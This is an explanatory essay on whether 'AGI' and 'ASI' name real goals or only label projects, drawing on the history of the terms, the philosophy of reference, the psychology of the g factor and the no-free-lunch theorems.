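# Do AGI and ASI Name Goals or Label Projects?

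## What do AGI and ASI stand for, and what is being asked about them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system as broadly capable as a human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or often just "superintelligence") is, loosely, an AI system far better than the best humans in practically every field. Both terms contrast with "narrow" AI, meaning programs that handle one kind of task, such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

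For years, only small groups of researchers used either term. By 2024, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, AGI appeared in press releases, government strategies and computer science papers, and companies such as OpenAI presented it as the ultimate goal of AI research. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* added "artificial superintelligence" in March 2025, defining it as AI that is much more intelligent than any human and can think, act and learn independently.

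Both definitions are loose because people who use the terms disagree about exactly what they mean. Some critics doubt that the terms are specific enough for anyone to aim at, and suspect that AGI and ASI are project labels mistaken for goals. A goal is a described outcome that can guide choices and that someone could, at least in principle, recognise once it had come about. A project label only groups people, money and work under one name, whether or not they share a described outcome.

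### Where the words came from

The ambition to build a general machine is older than the terms "AGI" and "ASI". "Artificial intelligence" itself began as the title of a project. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, relying on the Oxford English Dictionary, traces it to a 1955 grant application in which four researchers requested funding for a two-month, ten-man summer study at Dartmouth College. In 1970, decades before "AGI" came into circulation, one of the four, Marvin Minsky, predicted what is recognisably a general machine, one that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke.

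The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods by machines that place individual molecules. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, feared that such manufacturing, advanced AI, or both together would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

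In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud, the first person known to have used the term AGI, introduced it as a hazard and did not recommend building it. He also expected real systems to be only roughly humanlike and to bypass human equivalence, so he did not expect a clear moment when a machine matches a person. Both views fit poorly with how the term was later used.

The phrase spread from a different source. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as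 a Field* (2013) that the phrase lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion he got. He learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured a rival term, "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "AGI" had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Yet Goertzel openly acknowledges the flaws of his own term. He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

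Springer's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* shows that the hardcover came out on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, though Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and others to 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that a "body of work" had so far gone without a name and that they were naming it AGI. They distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its focus on engineering general intelligence in the short term, so in this usage AGI is primarily a kind of research. They also gave a definition of the systems they hoped for, which they called loose and which TRT World quotes. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including ones unknown when the system was made. Gubrud's earlier definition did not require self-understanding. The two earliest definitions therefore differ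 on a machine that can run a factory but has no understanding of itself, which could meet Gubrud's definition but not Goertzel and Pennachin's.

The idea of ASI has a longer history, under other names. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

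The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that most later writers repeat. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and general wisdom as well as creativity in science. He leaves open whether such an intellect is conscious and what it is made of, which could be networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

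Bostrom changed Good's "all" to "practically every". No machine could meet Good's condition if it were taken literally, since nobody can far surpass a careful human at noughts and crosses, where a careful human can always force a draw. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) avoids this problem differently, by requiring performance in every cognitive domain to be either significantly better than that of all humans or impossible to improve on. But Bostrom's looser wording makes the intelligence explosion harder to infer. Good could infer it directly from his definition, because "all" intellectual activities include machine design. With "practically every field", the inference also requires the premise that machine design is not among the exceptions.

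Writers added "artificial" to "superintelligence" later, with little notice. New Savanna's *Superintelligence, WTF* (2025) reports a search of Google's scanned books that found a 1999 volume titled *Artificial Superintelligence*, but little use of "superintelligence" until Bostrom's book of that name in 2014. In October 2024, Nerlich's *Superintelligence* called ASI something of a buzzword, shortly after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

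### The argument that the terms are only labels

No single author seems to have originated the case against the two terms. Put in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Anyone can coin a term at will.
2. Coining a term does not by itself fix the conditions under which it applies.
3. Without such conditions, nothing counts as reaching the goal that the term is supposed to name.
4. So a term may be in wide use and still only label a project.

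Nobody disputes that people can coin or adopt terms at will, as Goertzel did with one he received by email. Step 2 is also uncontroversial as a general remark about words. The dispute begins when critics apply it to AGI and ASI, because Gubrud, Good and Bostrom each gave conditions along with the phrase they coined or adopted. To cover AGI and ASI, the argument needs a premise that the four steps leave out, that these conditions are too poor to sort systems into those that qualify and those that do not. Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Critics can point out that "much smarter" is no clearer than "intelligence", and Goertzel mentions a survey, co-authored by Legg, that collected more than 70 definitions of "intelligence". Defenders can answer that people apply many words competently without an agreed definition.

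Step 3 is close to true by the definition of a goal, though how exact the conditions have to be remains open. Step 4 is qualified by the word "may". The stronger conclusion, that AGI and ASI are only labels, does not follow, because one term can both name a goal and label a project. The Dartmouth application named a summer's work and also stated the conjecture it would pursue, that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

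Critics tend to focus on one part of this. William Benzon, on his blog New Savanna, argues that AGI never referred to a specific technology or set of mechanisms, and concludes that it was "an aspirational term, not a technical one". His premise seems right, but an aspiration is a sort of goal, and a goal can leave the mechanism open. Bostrom left it open on purpose, and a patient who wants a cure for a disease has a good goal without knowing how the cure will work. Benzon's remark weakens the case that AGI names a goal only if the thing aspired to is itself undescribed.

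### Vague, ill-formed and operational

How exact a goal must be depends on what is wrong with the term that names it. A vague term has clear cases on both sides and unclear ones in between. For example, a three-metre garden hedge is tall and a thirty-centimetre one is not, but people may disagree about a hedge of a metre and a half. A gardener can still aim for a tall hedge, choose plants accordingly and know when they have one. If AGI is vague in this way, step 3 does not apply to it. There would be a period when nobody could say whether AGI had arrived, but everyone could tell that systems before that period were not AGI and systems after it were.

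An ill-formed term has a more serious problem than a vague one. The conditions for applying it are missing or rest on a false assumption, so it has no clear cases at all. "Noon" at the North Pole is an example. Noon is the moment when the sun is highest in its daily path, but at the pole the sun stays at almost the same height all day, so no moment stands out, however good the instruments. If "general intelligence" assumes a single capacity that does not exist, or "superintelligence" a single scale that does not exist, then the terms are ill-formed and step 3 applies fully. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which pull against each other. The reply that all useful words have fuzzy edges does not answer her, because her objection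 is that general intelligence does not exist, not that the term is vague.

An operational definition uses a test or measurement to settle whether a term applies. A clinic, for instance, might define a fever as any reading of 38°C or above. The best-known operational definition of AGI is the "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, under which a machine qualifies if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Such a test gives a verdict, as step 3 requires, but it may not measure the right thing, since an engineer might build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and can do nothing else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the same complaint about giving machines exams written for people, because a machine's high score does not mean that it can do what a person with that score could do.

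A test can also make a vague term more precise, but it gives an ill-formed term a new meaning. A height limit in a planning rule sharpens "tall" without changing the subject. People at the pole may find it convenient to adopt another country's clock and have lunch at twelve, but doing so replaces the old notion of noon rather than revealing when noon falls there.

### Four questions that run together

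Arguments about AGI and ASI often slide between four questions:

- **Meaning.** Does the term have conditions of application at all?
- **Existence.** Does anything fit the term now, will anything fit it, or could anything?
- **Agreement.** Do the people who use the term mean the same thing by it?
- **Worth.** Is the thing worth pursuing?

A term can have a meaning even if nothing fits it, as with names for things not yet found, so defining "AGI" and "ASI" does not settle whether either exists. There are three different claims about their existence, and each needs different evidence. In 2024 some prominent computer scientists were arguing that AGI had already arrived with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Bostrom made a forecast in 1998, arguing that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the 21st century. Gopnik denies that there is such a thing as general intelligence,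 and if she is right, both of the other claims are false because no system could ever have it.

Whether people agree on a term's meaning is a separate question from whether that meaning is definite. "Football" means one game in Manchester and another in Dallas, though both are definite, and something similar happens with AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A reader who takes AGI to mean human-level ability will misread any forecast that uses the term this way. In 2022 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by New Savanna that nobody has a precise definition of AGI and that most people have "radically different definitions". These are separate problems. Imprecision makes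 the word vague, while radically different definitions would give it too many meanings, which a speaker could fix by saying which one they intended. Bostrom told TRT World that such differences mattered little while AGI was far off, but matter more as it gets closer and the details come into view.

Gubrud and Good differed on the worth of such machines. Gubrud expected that machines that replace human brains would make war harder to prevent. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Their definitions differ, but the machines they describe overlap enough for the two men to disagree, which they could hardly do if neither phrase meant anything.

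The phrase "meaningful goal" can mean a goal that has content or a goal that is worthwhile. Counting the blades of grass in a park has content, but hardly anyone would call it worthwhile. "Making everything better" sounds worthwhile but is too vague to act on. Someone who calls AGI a meaningless goal may mean that no system could count as reaching it, or that reaching it would do no good. A definition would answer the first complaint but not the second, and might even strengthen the second, as Gubrud's did.

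## Can a term have a meaning before anything fits it?

Most people who use "AGI" and "ASI" think that nobody has built either yet, though some say that AGI has already arrived. Philosophers of language have studied terms for things that don't exist for more than a century, mostly using planets and people as examples. Their work gives good reason to think that a word like "AGI" can have a meaning, and that arguments about AGI can be about something, even if nothing fits the word yet. It also identifies some kinds of term for which the lack of a referent (the thing a term picks out) does cause trouble.

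### Sense, reference and two unseen planets

In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the reference of an expression from its sense. "Hesperus" names the evening star and "Phosphorus" names the morning star. Both are Venus, so the names have the same reference. Yet someone who does not know this learns different things from "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names*. Frege explained this difference by giving the names different senses, which are roughly the ways they present their object. This distinction allows an expression to have a sense but no reference. Frege thought that people can understand a sentence containing such an expression, but that the sentence is neither true nor false.

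Bertrand Russell's analysis of descriptions, which he published in 1905, gives a different verdict. For Russell, a sentence of the form "the F is G" claims that there is an F, that there is only one, and that it is G. Take "the planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit is hot". If P stands for "is a planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit" and H for "is hot", the sentence becomes:

∃x (P(x) ∧ ∀y (P(y) → y = x) ∧ H(x))

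In words, exactly one thing meets condition P, and it is hot. If there is no such planet, the sentence is false, and only a meaningful sentence can be false. The analysis also explains how someone can truthfully deny that something exists. "The planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit does not exist" means only that no single thing meets P, which a speaker can say without referring to a missing planet. Russell also treated ordinary names as short for descriptions that the speaker has in mind.

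In 1846, as Ruffino recounts in *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths*, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier concluded that an unseen planet was causing small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Observers in Berlin found Neptune that September, close to where he had told them to look. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit did not match the calculations either, and again suggested unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

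Smit and Heylen (2024), in *Against Descriptive Names*, point out that before anyone knew that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not, people who used the two names had equivalent evidence. This makes it hard to believe that only "Neptune" was meaningful. It would be strange if astronomers needed a telescope to discover that they did not understand their own word "Vulcan". Savage, in *Four Problems with Empty Names*, similarly holds that the Greeks who worshipped Zeus were wrong about the world but not confused about what their words meant.

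Philosophers simplify the history slightly. In *Descriptively introduced names*, Le Verrier introduces the name "Neptune" for a planet that no one has yet identified by telescope, but the name seems to have come into use only after the Berlin sighting. The argument still works, because Le Verrier already had the description "the planet that disturbs Uranus", and the same comparison applies to that description.

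### The view that an empty name has no content

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised objections to Russell's theory of ordinary names. Suppose that "Aristotle" means "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Then "Aristotle was a philosopher" should be as trivial as "bachelors are unmarried", but it isn't, since Aristotle might have died in infancy. Or suppose that someone's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. On Russell's theory, that person would be referring to Oppenheimer when they said "Einstein". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) reports that many philosophers of language, perhaps most, have rejected description theories of names, such as Russell's, for reasons like these.

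A rival view, direct reference, goes back to John Stuart Mill and holds that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. Ruth Barcan Marcus compared names to tags. This works well for "Aristotle", but "Vulcan" has no bearer, so on this view it contributes nothing and leaves any sentence about Vulcan incomplete. Yet "Vulcan does not exist" is true, and astronomers took a long time to find that out. Defenders usually reply by separating what a sentence literally expresses from what people communicate with it. Someone who says "Vulcan does not exist" communicates the truth that there is no such planet, even if the sentence itself expresses nothing complete.

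Smit and Heylen defend the direct-reference view with a game. Ten balls of different sizes and colours move around a room, and in each round the players who pick the most popular ball win a prize. The players might settle on a rule such as "take the one furthest to the left", which can pick out a different ball each time, or they might settle on one particular ball. If they settle on a particular ball, Alice might keep track of it as the yellow one and Bob as the biggest one, but they are following the same convention, and these descriptions are only their private ways of following it. Smit and Heylen think that naming is like settling on a particular ball. Most people know only that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and they use this fact to keep track of whom the name is for, but it is not what "Gutenberg" means. People used "the planet that disturbs Mercury" in the same way for "Vulcan".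 It turned out that there was no such planet, so the convention had no object and the name had no content to contribute.

They admit that this sounds odd, but reply that theorists already accept similar oddities. For example, people readily judge "Susan is ready" true or false, although many theorists think the words alone leave out what she is ready for. *'Neptune' between 'Hesperus' and 'Vulcan'* (2005) uses the same planets to defend the opposite view, that a name for a hypothesised object works as a description, so "Vulcan" keeps its content.

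This dispute matters less for "AGI" and "ASI" than one might expect. Both sides agree that astronomers had a description of Vulcan in mind, that it guided their search, and that they could use it to communicate. They disagree about whether the description is part of the name's meaning or only accompanies it. Even if Smit and Heylen are right, a critic could conclude at most that a name with no description and no bearer is empty. That conclusion would not apply to "AGI", because Gubrud, Goertzel and Pennachin all supplied a description.

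### Julius and Newman 1

Some names are introduced only by a description. The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Julius", which he stipulated would name whoever invented the zip. Evans held that an ordinary name has no sense if it has no bearer, but that "Julius" would still have one. Chrisley, in *Singular Terms and Reference*, explains this through the rule that a theory of meaning would give for each name. For an ordinary name such as "Aphla", the rule is that "Aphla" refers to Aphla. This rule can be true only if Aphla exists, because the rule itself uses the name. For "Julius", the rule is that the name refers to a person if and only if that person alone invented the zip. This rule is true even if two people invented the zip together, and it explains why "Julius" would then refer to nobody.

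Chrisley objects that Evans classed "Aphla" and "Julius" together as expressions that contribute to a sentence's truth only by referring, so it is hard to see why a missing bearer should make one meaningless but not the other. *Names in free logical truth theory* opens with Evans's own remark that a language with names like "Julius" requires changes to classical logic, which assumes that every name has a bearer. These are problems for a theory of names, but they do not show that anyone has trouble understanding "Julius" or would be unsure what to look for in the patent records.

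The inventor of the zip is in the past, so a name for something that does not exist yet is a more relevant case for AGI. The American philosopher David Kaplan gave an example in *Quantifying In* (1968). He imagined giving the name "Newman 1" to whichever child is born first in the 22nd century, and denied that this would let him have beliefs about that child. He compared names to pictures. If he drew the typical man of a million years from now, and someone alive today happened to look exactly like the drawing, it would still not be a picture of that person, who had no part in producing it. Kaplan thought that a name is "of" someone, in the sense needed for beliefs about them, only if that person has a place in the causal story of how the speaker came by the name, which Newman 1 cannot have yet.

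Kaplan was more relaxed five years later in *Bob and Carol and Ted and Alice* (1973), where he allowed that one can name a thing by pointing blindly, as in spin-the-bottle, and that descriptions can also be blind. He called the description of the 22nd century's first child "near-blind".

Adams (1986), in *Time and Thisness*, discusses whether anyone can now refer to a future individual, using a version of the example set in the 21st century. He takes the best argument against this possibility from Keith Donnellan. Suppose people coin "Newman 1" and decades later meet the child, whose parents have called him John. Donnellan says it would be "outrageous" for them to tell John that they had known 25 years before his birth that he would be the first child of the century. Their way of introducing the name gave them no knowledge or beliefs about him.

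Adams agrees that they could not say this to John, but finds several possible explanations. Donnellan's own, like Kaplan's, is causal. Another is that they did have beliefs about John, but only under the name "Newman 1", much as someone can know things about Hesperus without knowing them about Phosphorus. A third is that "Newman 1" expresses a property only John could have, such as being the first child of the century in the actual world, without referring to him directly. Finally, "Newman 1 will be bald" may be a disguised general claim, meaning only that some child will be the first of the century and will be bald.

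Adams leans towards thinking that there are no facts yet about particular future individuals. He was born in 1937, and the history of the world up to 1935 could have continued without him, so in 1935 there were no facts specifically about him. He also discusses an argument from the logician Arthur Prior. A prophet long before Caesar's birth foretells that one man will be called Caesar and be murdered, and that another will be called Antony and have an affair with Cleopatra. The prophet then wonders whether it might be the other way round, with the second man called Caesar. Prior thinks there is nothing to wonder about, because the prophet had no particular men in mind to swap.

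Forecasts of AGI do not depend on who is right about Newman 1. When Bostrom predicted in 1998 that superhuman AI would come within decades, he was predicting that something would meet a condition, not speaking of a particular machine. Every position in Adams's discussion permits this kind of claim. The nearest thing to "Newman 1" is the title of Good's 1965 paper, which is about "the First Ultraintelligent Machine", and a reader loses nothing by taking that to mean whichever machine turns out to be first. In a note to *Quantifying In*, Kaplan suggests that some descriptions pick out an object as a set of specifications does, which is close to how an engineer uses a goal. Someone writes the description intending that there is or will be a thing that fits it, and that thing plays no part in producing the description.

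### A test for general terms

"Neptune", "Julius" and "Newman 1" are each meant to name one thing. "AGI" and "ASI" are general terms, like "bachelor" or "bridge", and can apply to many things or to none. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on names describes two steps by which such a word comes to apply to things. First, something establishes that "bachelor" means a man who has never married. The word then applies to everyone who meets that condition. If every man married tomorrow, there would be no bachelors, but the word would keep its meaning.

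The test for "AGI" is whether its conditions sort possible systems, including unbuilt ones, into those that qualify, those that do not and borderline cases. Gubrud's definition does this at least roughly. A machine that could learn to run a mine, fly an aeroplane and plan a battle as well as people do would qualify, but Deep Blue does not. A system that could do all the office work of a mining company but could not cope underground would be a borderline case. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also sorts systems this way. It excludes Deep Blue and explicitly excludes companies, while a machine that outdid every scientist but had poor social skills would be hard to place.

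Neither definition has to settle every case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that words such as "gold" and "cat" have "open texture". However long the list of conditions, some imaginable case will depend on a factor the list leaves out.

A term can pass this test fairly easily without being useful. If the only hedges that clearly counted as "tall" were above thirty metres, and the only ones that clearly didn't were below a centimetre, the word would have a meaning but would not help a gardener. A definition of AGI that clearly included only machines that can do everything, and clearly excluded only pocket calculators, would have the same fault, because nearly all the systems people build would fall in between.

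A performance test is also different from a meaning, even when it sorts things correctly. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, all ascetics, and nobody else, have matted hair. Matted hair would then perfectly identify ascetics, but "ascetic" would still not mean a person with matted hair, because the hair is not what makes someone an ascetic. Similarly, the coffee test could at best identify which systems are AGI, without giving the meaning of "AGI".

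### Gold, water and unicorns

In the 1970s Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", "water" and "tiger", differ from "bachelor" because they get their meaning partly from samples. People point to some gold, and the word then applies to anything with the same underlying nature, which chemists later found to be its atomic number. Being yellow and shiny helps people find gold but does not make something gold, since fool's gold is yellow and shiny too. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, and concluded that the liquid would not be water.

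Having no samples is a serious problem for a natural-kind term, and Kripke's example is the unicorn. He denied that finding a species with every feature the myths describe would prove that unicorns exist. In a passage that Savage quotes, he says that one would also need "a historical connection that shows that the myth is about these animals". Similarly, if a real detective had by pure coincidence done everything Sherlock Holmes does in Conan Doyle's stories, the stories would still not be about him. Kripke adds that many possible people could fit those stories and that nothing makes one of them the real Holmes. He concludes that "Holmes" could not have referred to anyone.

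Savage thinks Kripke's demand for a historical link is too strong. Her counterexample, which she takes from the philosopher Nathan Salmon, is "Noman", a name for the child who would have been born if a certain sperm had fertilized a certain egg. Noman was never conceived, so nobody ever met him, but the description is exact enough to identify which child he would have been. Savage concludes that "Noman" could have referred, although it does not.

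Under most definitions, "AGI" and "ASI" are like "bachelor" in that they apply to anything that meets certain conditions. Gubrud and Bostrom define the system by what it can do, not what it is made of. If a laboratory that had never heard of AGI built a machine that met Gubrud's conditions by accident, that machine would be an AGI, just as a man can be a bachelor without ever having heard the word.

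"General intelligence" can also be read as a name for whatever inner capacity makes humans so broadly able. On this reading, humans are the samples that fix the term's meaning. A machine that matched them by quite different means might then lack general intelligence, just as fool's gold looks like gold but isn't. If humans have no single capacity of this kind, the term would refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", the old chemists' word for a substance that burning things supposedly give off. Used this way, the term depends on a capacity that people either have or lack now.

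### What observation has to do with it

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a factual statement has meaning only if observation could, at least in principle, verify it. A standard objection is that observation does not seem able to verify this principle either. In any case, people can understand a condition without being able to check whether it is met. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius sneezed on his tenth birthday, but everyone knows what would make it true. Similarly, a definition of AGI could clearly specify which systems qualify even if engineers could not check a particular one.

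Such a definition would make a poor goal, however, if nobody could tell whether they had met it, which is a reason to choose its criteria carefully. Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement of self-understanding is meaningful, but it may be much harder to check that a machine understands itself than that it can run a mine.

### Meaning against existence

Whether a term's conditions are settled and whether there is anything for it to fit are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

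| | Something exists that the term fits or might fit | Nothing exists for it to fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions settled** | An exaflop computer today | An exaflop computer in 1990; a perpetual motion machine at any time |
| **Conditions not settled** | A powerful existing system that people disagree about calling AGI | Noon at the North Pole |

An exaflop computer performs a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. In 1990 that was at least ten million times faster than any machine in existence, but engineers knew what the phrase meant and could work towards it. In 2022 Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the mark on a standard test. The phrase now described a real machine, and its meaning had not changed. There had been a borderline case in 2020, when Folding@home, a project that pools the spare capacity of volunteers' computers, announced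 that it had passed an exaflop. People could reasonably disagree about whether a million scattered machines are "a computer", but that doubt did not make the goal meaningless for the people building Frontier.

A perpetual motion machine would do useful work forever without any supply of energy. Nobody could build one, because it would break the law of conservation of energy. Physicists can show this only because the description is clear enough to compare with the law. Similarly, a proof that AGI or ASI is impossible would need to start from a definition, so anyone who relied on such a proof would have trouble also claiming that the terms are meaningless.

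The existence of the disputed system does not give "AGI" a meaning either. Engineers can run the system, measure it and publish its scores, and two people who agree about every result may still disagree about whether it is AGI. More measurements will not settle the matter until they agree on which results would count. Building a more powerful system would help only if it met every condition anyone had proposed. By contrast, no exaflop computer existed in 1990, but everyone who understood the phrase could have said what to measure.

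## Is "general intelligence" a property a machine could have?

Definitions such as Gubrud's classify machines by what they can do. Some critics object that the word "general" in "AGI" still describes nothing that a machine, or even a person, could have. The objection has several versions, depending on whether critics take "general" to mean an ingredient of the mind, a correlation between test scores, the ability to solve every possible problem, or the range of things humans can do.

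### Phlogiston and the word processor

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston and to the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. In an October 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she calls it an outmoded scientific concept that "does not refer to anything real". She says a richer scientific frame can better explain whatever it once explained. As the blog describes her argument, some researchers used to think that humans had a general intelligence which a machine would need to copy, but scientists now break intelligence down into capabilities that can occur in different combinations. The Santa Fe Institute's abstract for a talk by Vallor goes further, challenging the "conceptual coherence" of general intelligence and urging scientists to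 help delegitimise the term in research and policy.

Comparing "general intelligence" to phlogiston better supports the claim that nothing fits the term than the claim that the term is ill-formed. Phlogiston, like a perpetual motion machine, was a clear enough idea to test. If burning things gave it off, a metal should get lighter when it burns, but careful weighing showed that metals get heavier.

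Vallor's argument also doesn't affect definitions based on what a system can do. Chemists kept the word "combustible" after they gave up phlogiston, because it still distinguished materials that burn from those that don't. Vallor may well be right about general intelligence as an inner capacity, but Gubrud's definition, like "combustible", doesn't depend on one.

4gravitons makes a similar reply in economic terms. The blog agrees that general intelligence makes a poor scientific goal, since computers vary independently in memory, speed, algorithms and starting assumptions. But "word processor" doesn't name a scientific kind either, and everyone knows it means a machine that handles enough of the work with words that offices stopped hiring people to do it by hand. AGI would be the same sort of product for a broader set of tasks. It wouldn't have to cover everything people do, just as word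 processors transformed secretarial work without doing all of a 1960s secretary's job. The reply relies on the empirical claim that many intellectual tasks "come bundled together". If they didn't, there would be many separate products and no single one for "AGI" to name.

The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, thinks that the economic version fails too. His best attempt at it defines AGI as a system that does, say, 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, about as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He objects that the list of important tasks keeps changing. Machines took over the work of monks who copied books and typesetters who set type, so on a literal reading "we have reached AGI several times". He concedes that fixing the list at January 2025 would give a viable definition, but says it would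 mean something else a year later. Including every task that will ever matter would make the definition untestable.

The first part of this seems wrong, because the printing press replaced hardly anyone but copyists, and the definition requires one system that does nearly all the tasks. A dated list isn't much of a defect either. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise as people's habits change, and a price index is still useful as long as they specify the basket. Togelius does show that anyone who uses the economic definition has to give the date of the list.

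### What the g factor measures

Psychologists have studied for over a century whether mental abilities come bundled in people. To explain why schoolchildren's results in different subjects rose and fell together, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that each person's score on each test has two parts:

score of person i on test j = a(j) × g(i) + s(i, j)

Here g(i) is person i's level of a common factor, a(j) is how heavily test j depends on that factor, and s(i, j) is whatever is specific to that person on that test. Factor analysis is the statistical method that estimates g from a table of scores. Togelius dismisses the result as factor analysis on tests that psychologists invented, and says different tests would give a different measure. Psychologists can answer that large and varied sets of tests tend to rank the same people in much the same order. But a common factor need not be a single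 capacity. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern of scores appears if each test draws on many small abilities and shares some of them with other tests.

More important for AGI, g describes differences between people. Suppose everyone had the same level of g. The first term in the formula would then be the same for everyone on any given test, the correlations would disappear, and a psychologist would find no g factor. Yet everyone could still read, count, plan a journey and learn a trade, so a g factor is not the same thing as breadth of ability.

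The correlation doesn't have to carry over to machines. Human brains grow to roughly the same plan, and health and schooling affect many abilities at once, so it isn't surprising that people's abilities are correlated. Engineers can build one ability without the others. Among pocket calculators, chess programs and translation programs, the machines that are best at one job are hopeless at the other two. A single machine that did all three jobs well would be broader than the rest, whatever the correlations among them. Language models trained on similar text may well show a common factor of their own, but this would reflect how they are made and would not show that they share whatever produces g in humans.

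### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Another of Togelius's arguments applies to both machines and people. He writes that if AGI means a system that can solve every possible problem within a fixed time, then it is impossible by the no-free-lunch theorem. Several theorems have this name. David Wolpert published the first, on learning from examples, in 1996. He proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms do equally well on average at cases they have not yet seen.

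A small example shows why. A learner knows that two mushrooms are safe and has to guess about a third. Two complete labellings fit what it knows, one in which the third mushroom is safe and one in which it is poisonous. If both are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. With more unseen mushrooms there are more possible labellings, but each guess is still right in exactly half of them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result as

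E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where d is the data the learner has seen, A and B are any two algorithms, and Φ is the expected error on unseen cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the error rate for any number of possible labels. With ten labels, every algorithm is wrong 90% of the time, which is no better than picking a label at random.

Engineers often choose between algorithms by testing them on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert points out that always keeping the worst would work just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

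The usual reply is that real problems are not an even sample of the possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple data are by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A very short program can output a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the shortest program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the full list. Real data compress well, whereas fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, so a typical "possible problem" is patternless noise from which nobody could learn anything.

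Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one learner can exploit this in unrelated fields. They rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks, into images and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial layout, and what they learned was simple enough to guarantee most of their accuracy on new cases.

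Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about the version of the theorem that covers searching for the best option. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds if and only if shuffling the answers to any of them produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the temperatures among the towns on a weather map, for example, produces a possible map, but not one that a forecaster will ever face. They think the classes of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

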